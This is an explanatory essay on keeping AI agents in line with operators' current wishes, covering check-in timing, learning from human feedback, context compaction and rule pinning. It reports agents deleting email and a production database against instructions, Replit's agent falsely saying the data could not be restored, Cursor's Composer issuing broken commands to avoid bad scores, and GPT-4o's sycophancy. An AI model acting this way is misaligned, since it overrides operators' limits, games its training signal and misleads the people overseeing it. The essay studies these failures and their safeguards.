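Eisma and his co-authors repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and found almost the same rates. Their eye tracker also let them compare each look with what the pointer was doing at the time, which Senders could not record. The students were two to three times as likely to look at a pointer near its mark as at one 45 degrees away, and they looked more at pointers that were moving fast. They also neglected fast dials at the edges of the display, and caught only about half of all crossings to within half a second.

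People check on an agent when trouble seems near and when checking is easy, rather than at regular intervals. That is sensible if trouble shows on the display, but an agent that is steadily deleting files its operator now wants to keep may show no sign of trouble there.

The theorem is of limited use for wishes modeled as a random walk, which has no highest frequency, so no sampling rate captures all of it. Someone has to weigh the benefit of each look instead, and *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (Sheridan, 1970) gives a procedure for doing so. The procedure assumes that the supervisor resets the controls after each look using the best information available. Before looking, the supervisor estimates how much each possible finding would improve the settings, then averages those improvements, weighted by their probabilities.

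People don't quite follow such a strategy. In an experiment by Sheridan and Rouse, subjects predicted a randomly disturbed signal and chose their own prediction intervals. They tended to avoid long intervals even when those were best. In the storage example, checking in twice as often as necessary is a precaution that adds little to the total cost, but checking in four times as often raises it by 45%.

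### Age of information

Network engineers use a measure called the age of information, which closely resembles the age of intent. *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (2026) defines it at time t as Δ(t) = t − u(t), where u(t) is when the source produced the newest update received so far. Most research on the age of information concerns sensors, so it provides useful mathematics but no evidence about how quickly people change their minds.

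If an operator's wishes follow a random walk, the expected squared error in the agent's estimate of them grows in proportion to the age of its latest information. If the wishes wander but tend to return to a usual level, the error grows more and more slowly and eventually levels off. For signals of this second kind, choosing when to sample based on the signal's value can produce less error than the schedule that keeps age lowest. For example, a thermometer could send a reading only when the temperature has moved far enough from the last reading it sent.

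Only the operator can compare what she wants now with what she last told the agent, and a few days later she may not remember what she said. The agent can make the comparison easier by showing her a short statement of what it currently thinks she wants.

Research on remote prediction has found that older information can be more useful than newer information. If the IT department frees up space for a large backup every Friday, what the operator wanted last Friday may be a better guide to what she wants this Friday than what she wanted on Thursday.

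Requiring a second opinion can also make a decision less current. *Decision Age* (2026) studies military systems that combine reports from several sensors. Adding sensors keeps the information fresher if any one report is enough. But if the system needs all of them, the decision is as old as the oldest report, so an extra sensor improves detection while making the decision staler. Suppose the storage agent needs both IT and finance to approve a deletion. If IT approved it an hour ago but finance, which needs the invoices, approved it on Monday, the decision is as old as finance's approval.

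Age also ignores how relevant information is and when the receiver uses it, according to the survey *From Information Freshness to Semantics of Information and Goal-oriented Communications* (2025). A message sent five minutes ago about the price of disks is fresh but irrelevant to an agent handling invoices. An approval that reaches the agent promptly on Monday is two days old if the agent acts on it on Wednesday. Some newer measures therefore count age until the receiver acts on the information.

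### Checking in when something happens

The random walk is the least realistic part of the interval formula, because it means that what the operator wants shifts slightly every hour. The head of IT wants the same thing until Tuesday morning, when finance tells her about an audit and what she wants changes all at once.

Sudden changes don't by themselves alter the arithmetic much. Suppose the operator's wishes change once every 40 working hours on average, and she needs 40 minutes to repair each hour of work the agent does on the old ones. The expected repair time is again T/2 + L minutes per hour, so the agent should still check in every 2 hours. But it will then ask about 20 times for every change, and she will answer "nothing new" to about 19 of those questions. She may start giving that answer without thinking, even when something has changed.

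The agent can do better if it notices the events that change her mind, such as an email from finance or the start of a new project. Suppose it recognises the events behind three-quarters of the changes and asks her at once, but three out of four of its alarms are false. Routine check-ins then only need to catch the remaining changes, so one every 4 hours is enough. Excluding the time lost to lag, which is unchanged, she loses 1.15 minutes an hour instead of 2.

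Users seem to want something similar. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026), a study of how people hand over long projects, suggests that an AI should agree with its user beforehand on when to check in, for example when it reaches a milestone, such as the outline of a literature review, or meets an ambiguity, such as whether to include preprints. The participants wanted a high degree of control without the burden of constant management. While it waits for an answer, the AI could gather the information the user needs to decide.

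An agent can also check in after a certain number of steps. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) models a user who checks the result at each checkpoint. If it is wrong, she goes back to the last step she verified, searches forward for the first error, corrects it and waits while the agent redoes everything from there. Longer gaps between checkpoints mean she has more steps to search and the agent has more to redo, but frequent checkpoints interrupt her. The model works backwards from the end of the job to find the set of checkpoints that should minimize the total time.

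In their experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the model's checkpoints and 265 seconds when people checked only at the end. Of the 48 people, 39 preferred the checkpoints. Checkpoints saved about 29% of the time when the error came early in the task and about 2% when it came in the middle, but they made the task 4.5% longer when it came late.

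The participants did not try a simpler rule, such as checking every four steps, so the experiment is stronger evidence for intermediate checks than for the model's exact timing. The model also assumes the task has a clear right answer. An operator who changes her mind halfway through may reject steps that were correct when the agent took them.

The simulated agents got between 87.5% and 93% of their steps right. An agent that gets 90% of its steps right completes a ten-step job without error about 35% of the time, and one that gets 99% right does so about 90% of the time. Better agents therefore need fewer checks of this kind, but their operators will change their minds as often as before. If the better agent is also faster, it does more work on outdated wishes in every hour of lag. An agent that works four times as fast could multiply w by four. In the earlier example, the best interval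 would then fall from two hours to one, and the time lost to the three-hour lag would rise from 3 minutes an hour to 12.

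## What happens to an agent that learns from late, missing or biased reactions?

So far, the head of IT's corrections have affected only the current job. Some agents also use people's reactions as training data, so a complaint about this week's clean-up changes how the agent handles the next one. If the agent learns the wrong lesson from the complaint, it will repeat the error in later jobs for everyone who uses it.

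### Predicting approval

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, a method that much later work builds on. A person watches the agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent learns to predict how strongly the person would approve of each action in each situation, and takes the action with the highest predicted approval.

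A TAMER agent does not plan ahead. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, and it may have to work out which of several hundred earlier moves led to a reward at the end. A TAMER agent doesn't have to do this, because its human trainer judges each move by where it is likely to lead.

A trainer needs time to react, so TAMER spreads each signal over the recent actions she might have meant. In one test, a simulated car acted about every 0.15 seconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that reactions took between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, with every delay in that range equally likely. If the trainer presses a key just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

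Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. The best other programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands, but they needed thousands of games and had learned nothing in the first hundred. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they could not improve the agent further.

TAMER makes no update when the trainer gives no feedback, since she may be satisfied or have stopped paying attention. If it had counted silence as a score of zero, the agents would have gradually lowered their ratings of moves their trainers had praised.

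*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) used a neural network for the predictions and assumed that a reaction referred to something that happened 0.2 to 4 seconds earlier. With 15 minutes of feedback, people trained agents to play the Atari game Bowling, often better than the trainers themselves could.

These windows suit someone who is watching a screen. Suppose the head of IT last looked at the drive three hours ago, and the agent finishes ten batches an hour. Her thumbs-down could concern any of thirty batches, so each gets about 3% of the blame, even if she objected to only one. If she wrote a sentence naming the folder, the agent would be able to assign the blame correctly.

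### Comments on what the agent does now

TAMER assumes that the same action in the same situation deserves the same reaction, whatever the agent did before. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this by asking people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. Every dog took the same mediocre route on its third run, after two runs that were bad, mediocre or good.

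People rewarded improvement. On a scale from −50 to 50, they gave the first step of the third run an average of +9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been mediocre all along, and −10.8 if it had been good.

MacGlashan and colleagues therefore treat a reaction as a comment on the agent's policy, the rule by which it currently chooses actions. In their method, COACH, feedback stands for the advantage of an action:

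A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here Q is the value of taking action a in situation s, and V is the value of what the agent usually does there. Suppose the agent's usual action is worth 2. An action worth 4 should then earn praise of +2. Once the agent has learned to always take the best action, worth 5, the action worth 4 should earn −1 and the best action should earn 0, because the trainer now expects it. This also fits the observation that trainers give less feedback as an agent improves, although they may just be getting tired.

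TAMER can go wrong when a trainer gives less feedback over time. MacGlashan and colleagues gave a small robot many rapid rewards for staying still near a ball, then trained it to drive towards a cylinder. When both objects were present, it correctly stayed still, and they gave it one reward. That single reward lowered TAMER's estimate of the value of staying still to below its estimate for driving, so the robot drove off. In COACH, by contrast, any reward for an action makes that action more likely, and no feedback means no change.

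With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. One of the researchers did the training, so the result is weak evidence of how well an untrained person would do. The method relies on the trainer reacting to the agent's current behaviour. To allow for her reaction time, COACH applies her feedback to what the agent did a fifth of a second earlier. That adjustment would not help an operator who is commenting on last week's version of the agent.

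### Taking over the controls

A trainer can also show an agent what to do. The simplest way is to record her doing the job and train the agent to copy her. But the agent soon makes a small mistake that she never made. That mistake puts it in a situation the recordings do not cover, where it makes a larger one.

In 2011 Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed an algorithm called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). The agent runs, an expert labels each situation it reached with the action she would have taken, and the agent retrains on the old and new examples together. The expert never has control, so she cannot prevent a crash. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, 2018) describes a drone project in which a person supplied the labels after each flight while watching a slowed-down video. The corrections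 therefore came late, which can make training unstable.

Labelling during the run can worsen a driver's steering, because the controls seem to lag when she turns the wheel and the car does not respond. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) lets the person take full control whenever she sees the need, and it worked better than DAgger or plain copying on simulated and real driving tasks. Goecks and colleagues trained a simulated drone on demonstrations, then let a person take over when it went astray. It landed on its platform more reliably than a drone trained on demonstrations alone, with 32% less data on average.

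An agent learns more when a person takes over than when they give a thumbs-down, but the person has to keep watching. In other versions of this approach, the robot requests help itself. ThriftyDAgger, for example, does so when a situation is unfamiliar or looks likely to end in failure, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026).

The moment of takeover also affects what the robot learns. In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a simulated robot to open a drawer, using the same number of expert actions for each. The robot later succeeded 42% of the time if the expert had taken over immediately, and 78% if she had waited until step 80. An expert who takes over early uses her effort to demonstrate things the robot can already do. One who takes over late may start after the part the robot needs to learn, so the recording shows how to recover from the mistake but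 not how to avoid it.

The system adjusts when it asks the expert for help. If the expert's first movement undoes the robot's last one, the robot asks sooner next time. If the expert does what the robot would have done, it asks later. This gave the highest success rate in 13 of 15 simulated settings. But the "human-gated" method in those tests used a program that took over only after a predefined kind of failure, and an attentive person might well have stepped in earlier.

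The storage agent's operator is nearly always late in this sense. If the head of IT restores the 2019 invoices on Thursday, the record shows somebody restoring invoices. An agent that copies her might keep deleting the invoices and then restoring them.

### A trainer who is slow, distracted and soon gone

Most of these experiments had a willing trainer who stayed to the end. *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) used a more realistic simulated trainer. Its feedback was limited to "good" or "bad", often arrived late, was missing for some actions at random, and in some runs stopped permanently after 30 attempts at the task.

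Their agent keeps two sets of estimates. One, Q, predicts the reward built into the task, and the other, H, predicts the trainer's reactions as TAMER does. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

α_q Q + α_h H,

where the α terms are weights that start out equal. The weight on the trainer's reactions shrinks by 0.01% at every step, which halves it after about 6,900 steps. Early on, the reactions steer the agent towards promising actions. Later it relies on the task's own reward.

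The tests were a maze on an 8-by-8 grid and a taxi game in which the agent picks up and delivers a passenger. Feedback arrived immediately 30% of the time, one step late 60% of the time and two steps late 10% of the time. The agent did not have these probabilities and treated the three timings as equally likely.

Adding prompt signals from the trainer to the task's reward helped the agent. When the signals were delayed, it did about as well as an agent that received no feedback. Every method did worse when feedback was rarer, and Deep TAMER, which learns only from feedback, declined most. It also stopped improving once the trainer left, whereas DQN-TAMER kept getting better. In a demonstration with a toy car, a system used a camera to classify a person's facial expression and treated a happy one as approval. It confused approval with disapproval about 15% of the time, but the car still learned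 its maze.

An agent can learn from poor feedback if it has a rough model of the delay and a second source of information. That source was reliable in the maze because the trainer wanted the agent to reach the exit. A storage agent's built-in reward might be the amount of space it frees. Under the same design, the agent would give less weight to the operator's reactions each day and more to disk space. That would be a mistake if her reactions are the only sign that she wants the invoices kept.

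### Robots that learn on the job

People have usually trained robots on corrections in rounds, collecting data, retraining the robot and sending it back to work. In *Training in Deployment*, Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) do all of this in one session of less than an hour. A two-armed robot works on a task such as folding a towel or fitting a screwdriver bit into a holder, a person takes over when necessary, and the robot receives an updated policy after every five successful attempts. On the screwdriver task, the person controlled only 3.7% of the recorded steps.

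The system records whether the human or the robot performed each action, but doesn't score how good the action was. With that label, the robot completed 80% of the stages of the screwdriver task on its own, compared with 65% without it and 67.5% when it learned only from the human's actions. The finished robot performed about as well as one that had collected data for the same time and trained on it afterwards, but the operator's corrections took effect sooner, while she was still there.

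Gu and colleagues keep only the attempts that a person confirms as successful, and acknowledge that this may bias the training data. If every attempt fails when the towel is in a certain awkward position, the data will contain no examples of that position.

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) also keep the failures and train on them with reinforcement learning. Sixteen robots shared one policy across eight tasks, including restocking shelves and brewing tea, and the policy learned from both their own attempts and people's interventions. After four hours it averaged 95%. On the four longest tasks it scored 91%, compared with 73% for a version of HG-DAgger that learned only from successful runs.

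Corrections take people's time, so some groups are trying to need fewer of them. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), 96 robots started with expert supervision and then learned from their own pooled attempts, which raised success at packaging phones from 79.2% to 98.3%. This is a good way to improve at a job when the goal stays the same and success is easy to judge. But if the customer decides to have a leaflet in the box too, the robots won't learn that from more attempts at the old job.

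### A new version every five hours

Software agents can learn from far more people at once. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trains its own coding model, Composer, on what users do. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) from users' sessions with the current version. It turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it for regressions and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can ship several versions in a day.

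Cursor compared versions by giving them to different groups of users. The model's edits stayed in the users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, but they come from people doing their own work, and Cursor finds people's behaviour much harder to simulate than the computers they work on.

The speed also keeps the training data current. Reactions to an older model may concern mistakes the new one no longer makes, and they cannot cover mistakes it has just started making. Jackson and colleagues say outdated reactions make training harder and raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data, the signal is so noisy that each update needs a large batch.

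Missing data caused a stranger problem. To work on a user's code, Composer has to issue commands in a set format, for instance to read a file, and Cursor at first threw away examples in which a command was invalid. Composer learned to issue a broken command on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because then it never received a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures. (Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, since it paid no penalty for code it had not written.)

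Random gaps in feedback slowed down the agents in the maze, but the gaps in Composer's feedback were not random, because its own behaviour determined which examples Cursor discarded. Any rule that skips some cases gives an agent a chance to raise its score by influencing which cases are skipped. For example, if a storage agent's training ignored unreviewed jobs, the agent could improve its score by finishing its worst work when nobody was likely to review it.

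Composer now usually gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks and return to the user every few hours or less often. They expect feedback to become rarer but clearer, because the user will be judging a finished piece of work. Feedback will also come later, so if a task takes six hours and Cursor releases a version every five, the user will be reacting to a model that Cursor has already replaced.

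### What a reaction leaves out

Even a prompt reaction to the current model may be weak evidence of what the person wants. Leaving an edit in place is as ambiguous as silence, because a programmer may do it even when she dislikes the edit. If rewriting a clumsy function would take her ten minutes and putting up with it would waste only three, she keeps it, and it counts as an edit that persisted. The fall in dissatisfied messages is some evidence that Composer's users were happier, though users who have given up on the tool don't send complaints either.

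Pooling reactions hides the people who differ from the majority. Suppose 100 operators share a storage agent that starts deleting old files without asking. Ninety of them gain convenience worth 1 each and give it a thumbs-up. The other ten lose files worth 20 each and give it a thumbs-down. These ratings don't record the size of a gain or loss, so the average reaction is +0.8 on a scale from −1 to +1. Training therefore encourages the deletions, although they leave the operators 110 worse off in total.

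Even if the ten had lost almost nothing, the agent would still be acting against their wishes, and more confidently after each update. Cursor is looking into versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would each average over a smaller group. But one person's change of mind is a tiny part of even a small company's data, so she is better off telling the agent directly.

### The GPT-4o rollback

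In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it separately.

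OpenAI's checks before release relied partly on the same kind of reaction. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that might have supported their concern, and it sided with the users. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

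The ratings were probably sincere, but people tend to rate an answer just after reading it, when it is pleasant to be told they are right and before they find out whether the advice was any good. Many of these reactions therefore came too early, whereas the maze agents did worse when reactions came late. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also conceded that one default personality cannot suit 500 million weekly users, and promised them more ways to adjust it.

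It is uncertain how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the problem, since several changes went out together and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher whose comments appear in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, considers it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. The two views are compatible if a company uses thumbs-down ratings to find faults and is much more cautious about rewarding a model for thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI decided to change its release process and said it would in future hold back a model over concerns about its behaviour, even when users in a trial preferred it.

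## Why do agents lose or ignore instructions during long tasks?

A correction can affect the current task without becoming training data, as long as the agent keeps it and acts on it. On a long task, the agent may fail to do either. Suppose that on Tuesday, before the storage agent reaches the 2019 invoices, the head of IT tells it to leave them alone, and it agrees. By Thursday it may have deleted them anyway. The software that runs the agent may have replaced her message with a summary that left out the instruction, or the agent may still have had the message and acted against it.

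### How a condition disappears from a summary

A language model keeps no memory between steps, so at each step the software around it, often called the harness, sends it the conversation so far, including the operator's instructions, the agent's own actions and its tools' output. The context window is the most text the model can take in at once, and it ranges from about 100,000 to a million tokens for the models in recent tests. When the window is nearly full, the harness asks a model, usually the same one, to summarise the work, then discards the conversation and continues from the summary. Summer Yue blamed this process, called compaction, when her agent began deleting her email.

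Some harnesses also let the agent keep notes in files. OpenClaw, the program Yue used, stores them as plain text. According to its documentation page *Memory*, the model "remembers" only what gets written to disk.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, re-created Yue's case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and a mailbox of 460 messages:

1. The user asks the agent to go through the whole inbox and suggest what to delete, but not to act until told to.
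2. The agent lists the messages, up to 25 at a time, with their full text. The mailbox holds about 157,000 tokens, and the harness compacts the conversation at 100,000.
3. The model writes a summary. In one session the summary gave the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, and left out the condition.
4. A script playing the user writes "Keep going." The agent, which now has a task and no condition, deletes ten emails.

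The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted mail without permission in 30 of 100 sessions. This happened in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary had kept the condition, and in 28 of the 75 where it had not. These rates are rough because the 100 sessions continued from only 20 summaries.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, explain that the task survives compaction because the agent can't continue without it, whereas an agent that loses a condition can still continue, but incorrectly. The agent could also work out the task again from half-finished lists and files. It couldn't recover a condition like "Ask before deleting" this way, because an agent that has obeyed it hasn't deleted anything yet and so has left no evidence of the instruction.

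Summaries also stay about the same length however long the log is. When Wang and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b summarize a tool-using agent's logs, it wrote about 530 tokens for a 10,000-token log and 630 for a 100,000-token log. The best of the open models kept about 90% of users' conditions when summarizing the shorter logs and 36% when summarizing the longer ones.

### How often rules go missing

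Wang and colleagues planted 15 conditions (such as a request for metric units) in long chats, agent logs and research sessions. Summaries of this material kept 17% of the conditions on average. Stating a condition more forcefully, repeating it or giving it late in the conversation improved its chances, but not by enough to rely on.

Summaries kept more of the instructions in real sessions. Salle and colleagues extracted 269 constraints from 44 recorded sessions in which people worked with a coding agent, and the next summary kept 81% of them. The planted conditions were probably easier to drop because they had little to do with the conversations around them. In the real sessions, summaries lost only 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone, the group to which "Keep the 2019 invoices" would belong.

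The same researchers had newer models rebuild a program from scratch without copying the original, wrapping it or going online. These restrictions made up three rules. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.5 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.8 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.7, although the prompt for the summary expressly asked for constraints. Each summary builds on the one before, so a lost rule tends to stay lost. About one rule was missing after the first compaction and nearly two after the tenth. How early the harness compacted made no clear difference to how well the programs worked, so a developer who looked only at the scores would have noticed nothing. (Some models did cheat, but they started before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain why.)

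*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) links lost rules to forbidden actions more directly. Seven models received a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, and later a request that would break it. None broke the rule when they could see the whole conversation. After one compaction, they broke it 30% of the time overall, with rates from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Length alone did not explain the violations, since GLM-5.1 also obeyed the rule in a long, uncompacted conversation. It broke the rule in 60% of runs when Chen removed the rule from the summary by hand, and in none when Chen put it back.

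Compaction raised violations by only 6 percentage points for rules that the models would follow anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, but by 50 points for rules specific to one organisation. Training may teach a model to be careful with production databases in general, but it can't teach the model that a particular company's auditors want the invoices from 2019.

Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it, with 15 runs for each pairing. The table gives the share of runs in which the acting model broke the rule.

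| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's good record came mostly from its own summaries. When it was given DeepSeek's summaries instead, it broke the rule in half the runs. To judge whether an agent will respect her conditions, an operator therefore needs to know which model summarizes its history, but few products show this.

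The newest models in these studies date from the first half of 2026, and newer models may well write better summaries. Claude Opus 4.6 kept far more rules than GPT-5.3-Codex but still dropped about one in six.

### Agents that copy what came before

An agent can stop following an instruction that is still in its context. Researchers call this goal drift. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studied it in four models that each managed a simulated share portfolio. In the hardest version, the model's lasting goal was to cut emissions, but it first had to pursue profits for a while as a means to that end, then notice that this phase was over and switch back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly after 64 rounds of trading and more than 90,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds. The models were worse at selling shares they should no longer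 hold than at avoiding new purchases of the wrong kind.

Most of the drift disappeared when the researchers replaced the profit phase with a single long message of one repeated token, so distance from the instruction was not the main cause. When they replaced the model's earlier replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of those replies. The models seemed to be continuing whatever pattern appeared in their earlier replies. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

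Newer models are better at keeping to their goal, but they can still continue another model's drift. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and others through the same simulation, with emails and news stories urging them to abandon profits for the environment. The models kept to their goal for all 30 rounds. But when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued in the same direction, and only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the trading tests. Most of the models recovered well in a second simulation, where they had to order a hospital queue. An operator who brings in a better model to rescue a failing job would still be wise to start it fresh instead of giving it the old conversation.

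### Requirements that change halfway

An agent that continues the pattern of its earlier actions will also be slow to respond when its operator changes the goal. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profits for 15 rounds, then rewrote their standing instructions to demand low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits, although Sonnet switched when it could reason at length before acting. The test was harsh because nothing in the conversation announced the change, much as when an operator edits a settings file while the agent is running and assumes it will notice.

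Requirements can also arrive in pieces. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues split complete requests into fragments and gave them to 15 models one turn at a time. The models performed 39% worse on average than when they received the whole request at once, largely because they committed to an answer early and then built on it. The requirements never changed during the experiment. An operator who changes them has to get the agent to abandon an answer that was right when the agent settled on it.

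A message may even arrive while the model is still reasoning. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, also from 2025, found that performance could fall by up to 60% when an update to the problem arrived late in the reasoning. Products have begun to allow such interruptions anyway. According to OpenClaw's September *Release notes* (2026), users on some connections can correct ongoing work before GPT-6 Astra finishes its response. The correction reaches the model sooner, but the model still has to abandon the plan it was working on.

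Developers have few ways to find out whether an agent keeps following its user's current instructions during a long task. Salle and colleagues point out that most benchmarks set a fixed objective and run without a user, and they call for tests in which the user's instructions change over time.

### Summer Yue's inbox

When Yue tested her agent on a small inbox, it obeyed her instruction to wait for permission. On her real inbox, it retained the task but lost that instruction. In the screenshot that Willison describes, one of the agent's commands has the comment "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for messages on a keep list.

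Yue's own diagnosis was that compaction removed the condition, but she was not sure this was the full explanation. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, when another user suggested that the agent had standing instructions to be proactive, she replied that she had already deleted all of those she could find but might have missed something.

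OpenClaw documents a safeguard for this situation. Shortly before compaction, the harness silently reminds the model to write anything durable to its memory files. The model has to decide what counts as durable, and it may not include a condition attached to one afternoon's clean-up. 3DTested's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director* reports that the agent edited MEMORY.md, a file whose contents survive compaction, only after the deletions.

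Yue's orders to stop reached the chat but did not halt the agent. OpenClaw aborts a run when it receives certain messages. The release numbered for 24 February, the day after Willison's post, added "stop openclaw" and the exact words "do not do that" to those messages, and Yue had sent both among her three orders (OpenClaw, 2026). Presumably neither had worked as a command that evening, so the software would have handled them as ordinary messages. She ended the run by killing the agent's processes on her Mac mini, according to Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails*.

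### Replit's production database

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of a project belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission.

This agent apparently still had the instruction, since it repeated Lemkin's rule and admitted breaking it when he confronted it. The admission is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model can read a rule afterwards and repeat it even if the rule played no part in its decision. The agent's account was also unreliable, since it told Lemkin that he could not restore the data and he then did.

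Lemkin learned of the deletion only after it had happened, so an order to stop could not have helped him. Replit responded by separating the databases its agents use during development from the live ones.

### Keeping rules outside the conversation

The remedy with the least overhead is to store the operator's rules separately and put them back into the context after every compaction, which Chen calls pinning. With the rule pinned, none of the seven models broke it after an ordinary compaction, and pinning added only about 47 tokens. The models still completed 99% of the requests that the rules allowed.

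Chen pinned rules that were already known, but a harness has to find them in what the operator writes. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any lasting conditions into a list. It caught more than 90% of conditions overall, but it did worst on those that limit the agent's actions, such as drafting emails without sending them, catching 88%. At that rate, it would miss about one in eight of the conditions that Yue and the head of IT care about most.

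An agent can violate a condition even when it can see it. In the inbox experiment, restating the rule right after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of those 13, the agent wrote something resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete function at the same time.

Pinned rules can also go out of date. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents (2026)* reports that when facts reversed, memories that only added entries did worse than no memory, while those that withdrew contradicted entries stayed accurate. Once the audit is over, the head of IT, and nobody else, should be able to unpin the invoices. Chen tested a fake operator update that claimed to replace the pinned rules, and it raised violations from 0% to 17%. A label saying that nothing in the conversation could override the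 rules only reduced this to 10%. If the operator's authority consists of words in the conversation, somebody else can write the same words, so changes to pinned rules need a separate channel, such as a settings page behind a login.

Software can go further and enforce a rule itself. In the simulated mailbox, the delete function worked whenever the agent called it. If it had worked only after the user pressed a button, the agent could not have deleted anything without permission, whatever the summary contained. Replit's separation of databases likewise doesn't depend on the agent remembering a freeze. But software can enforce only rules it can check. It can refuse all deletions, or all deletions in one folder, but "keep anything finance might need" takes judgement, so a model has to apply it.

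### Tracing an action to its instruction

A button treats every deletion the same way. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) proposes a more selective check, which looks for what in the conversation justifies each action. Provenance analysis, or tracing where something came from, has long been used in databases and auditing.

Their system runs three checks before the agent takes any action that would change the outside world. It first tests whether the chosen tool suits the task, which catches an agent that sends Daniel $30 when the user wanted to request $30 from him. Second, it looks for the source of each detail, such as the amount. Third, it asks a model what the request would justify, without showing it the agent's proposed action, so that the model can't simply rationalise the agent's choice. If the request supports several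 different actions, the system blocks the agent so that it can ask the user which one they want.

The researchers compared this system with asking a model directly whether an action was what the user wanted, and averaged the results over 11 models. On a benchmark of mostly unclear requests, the system reduced the share of unwanted actions that got through from 44.3% to 2.1%. On a more mixed set of office tasks, it reduced the share from 32.4% to 18.7%, with no improvement for two of the strongest models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also interrupted 13% of successful office tasks instead of 31%. It cost about one cent per case and took about three seconds with a fast model.

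Yue's request for suggestions would not have justified a command to trash her mail, so this kind of check might have prevented the deletion. But the checker would have needed her original message, because a checker that reads the same summary as the agent will miss any condition the summary left out. The harness would therefore have to keep the operator's own messages in full for the checker to consult. The tests did not cover this problem, since their runs were about two steps long, too short for compaction to matter. The checker was also allowed to rely on the agent's plan, and the paper acknowledges that a faulty plan can make a wrong action look justified.

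On Wednesday the storage agent can still trace the deletion of the 2019 invoices to Monday's instruction, even though the operator has since changed their mind. To catch the mistake, the checker must also look for later messages that limit the instruction, and the trace should show how old the instruction is.

### Stop orders that bypass the model

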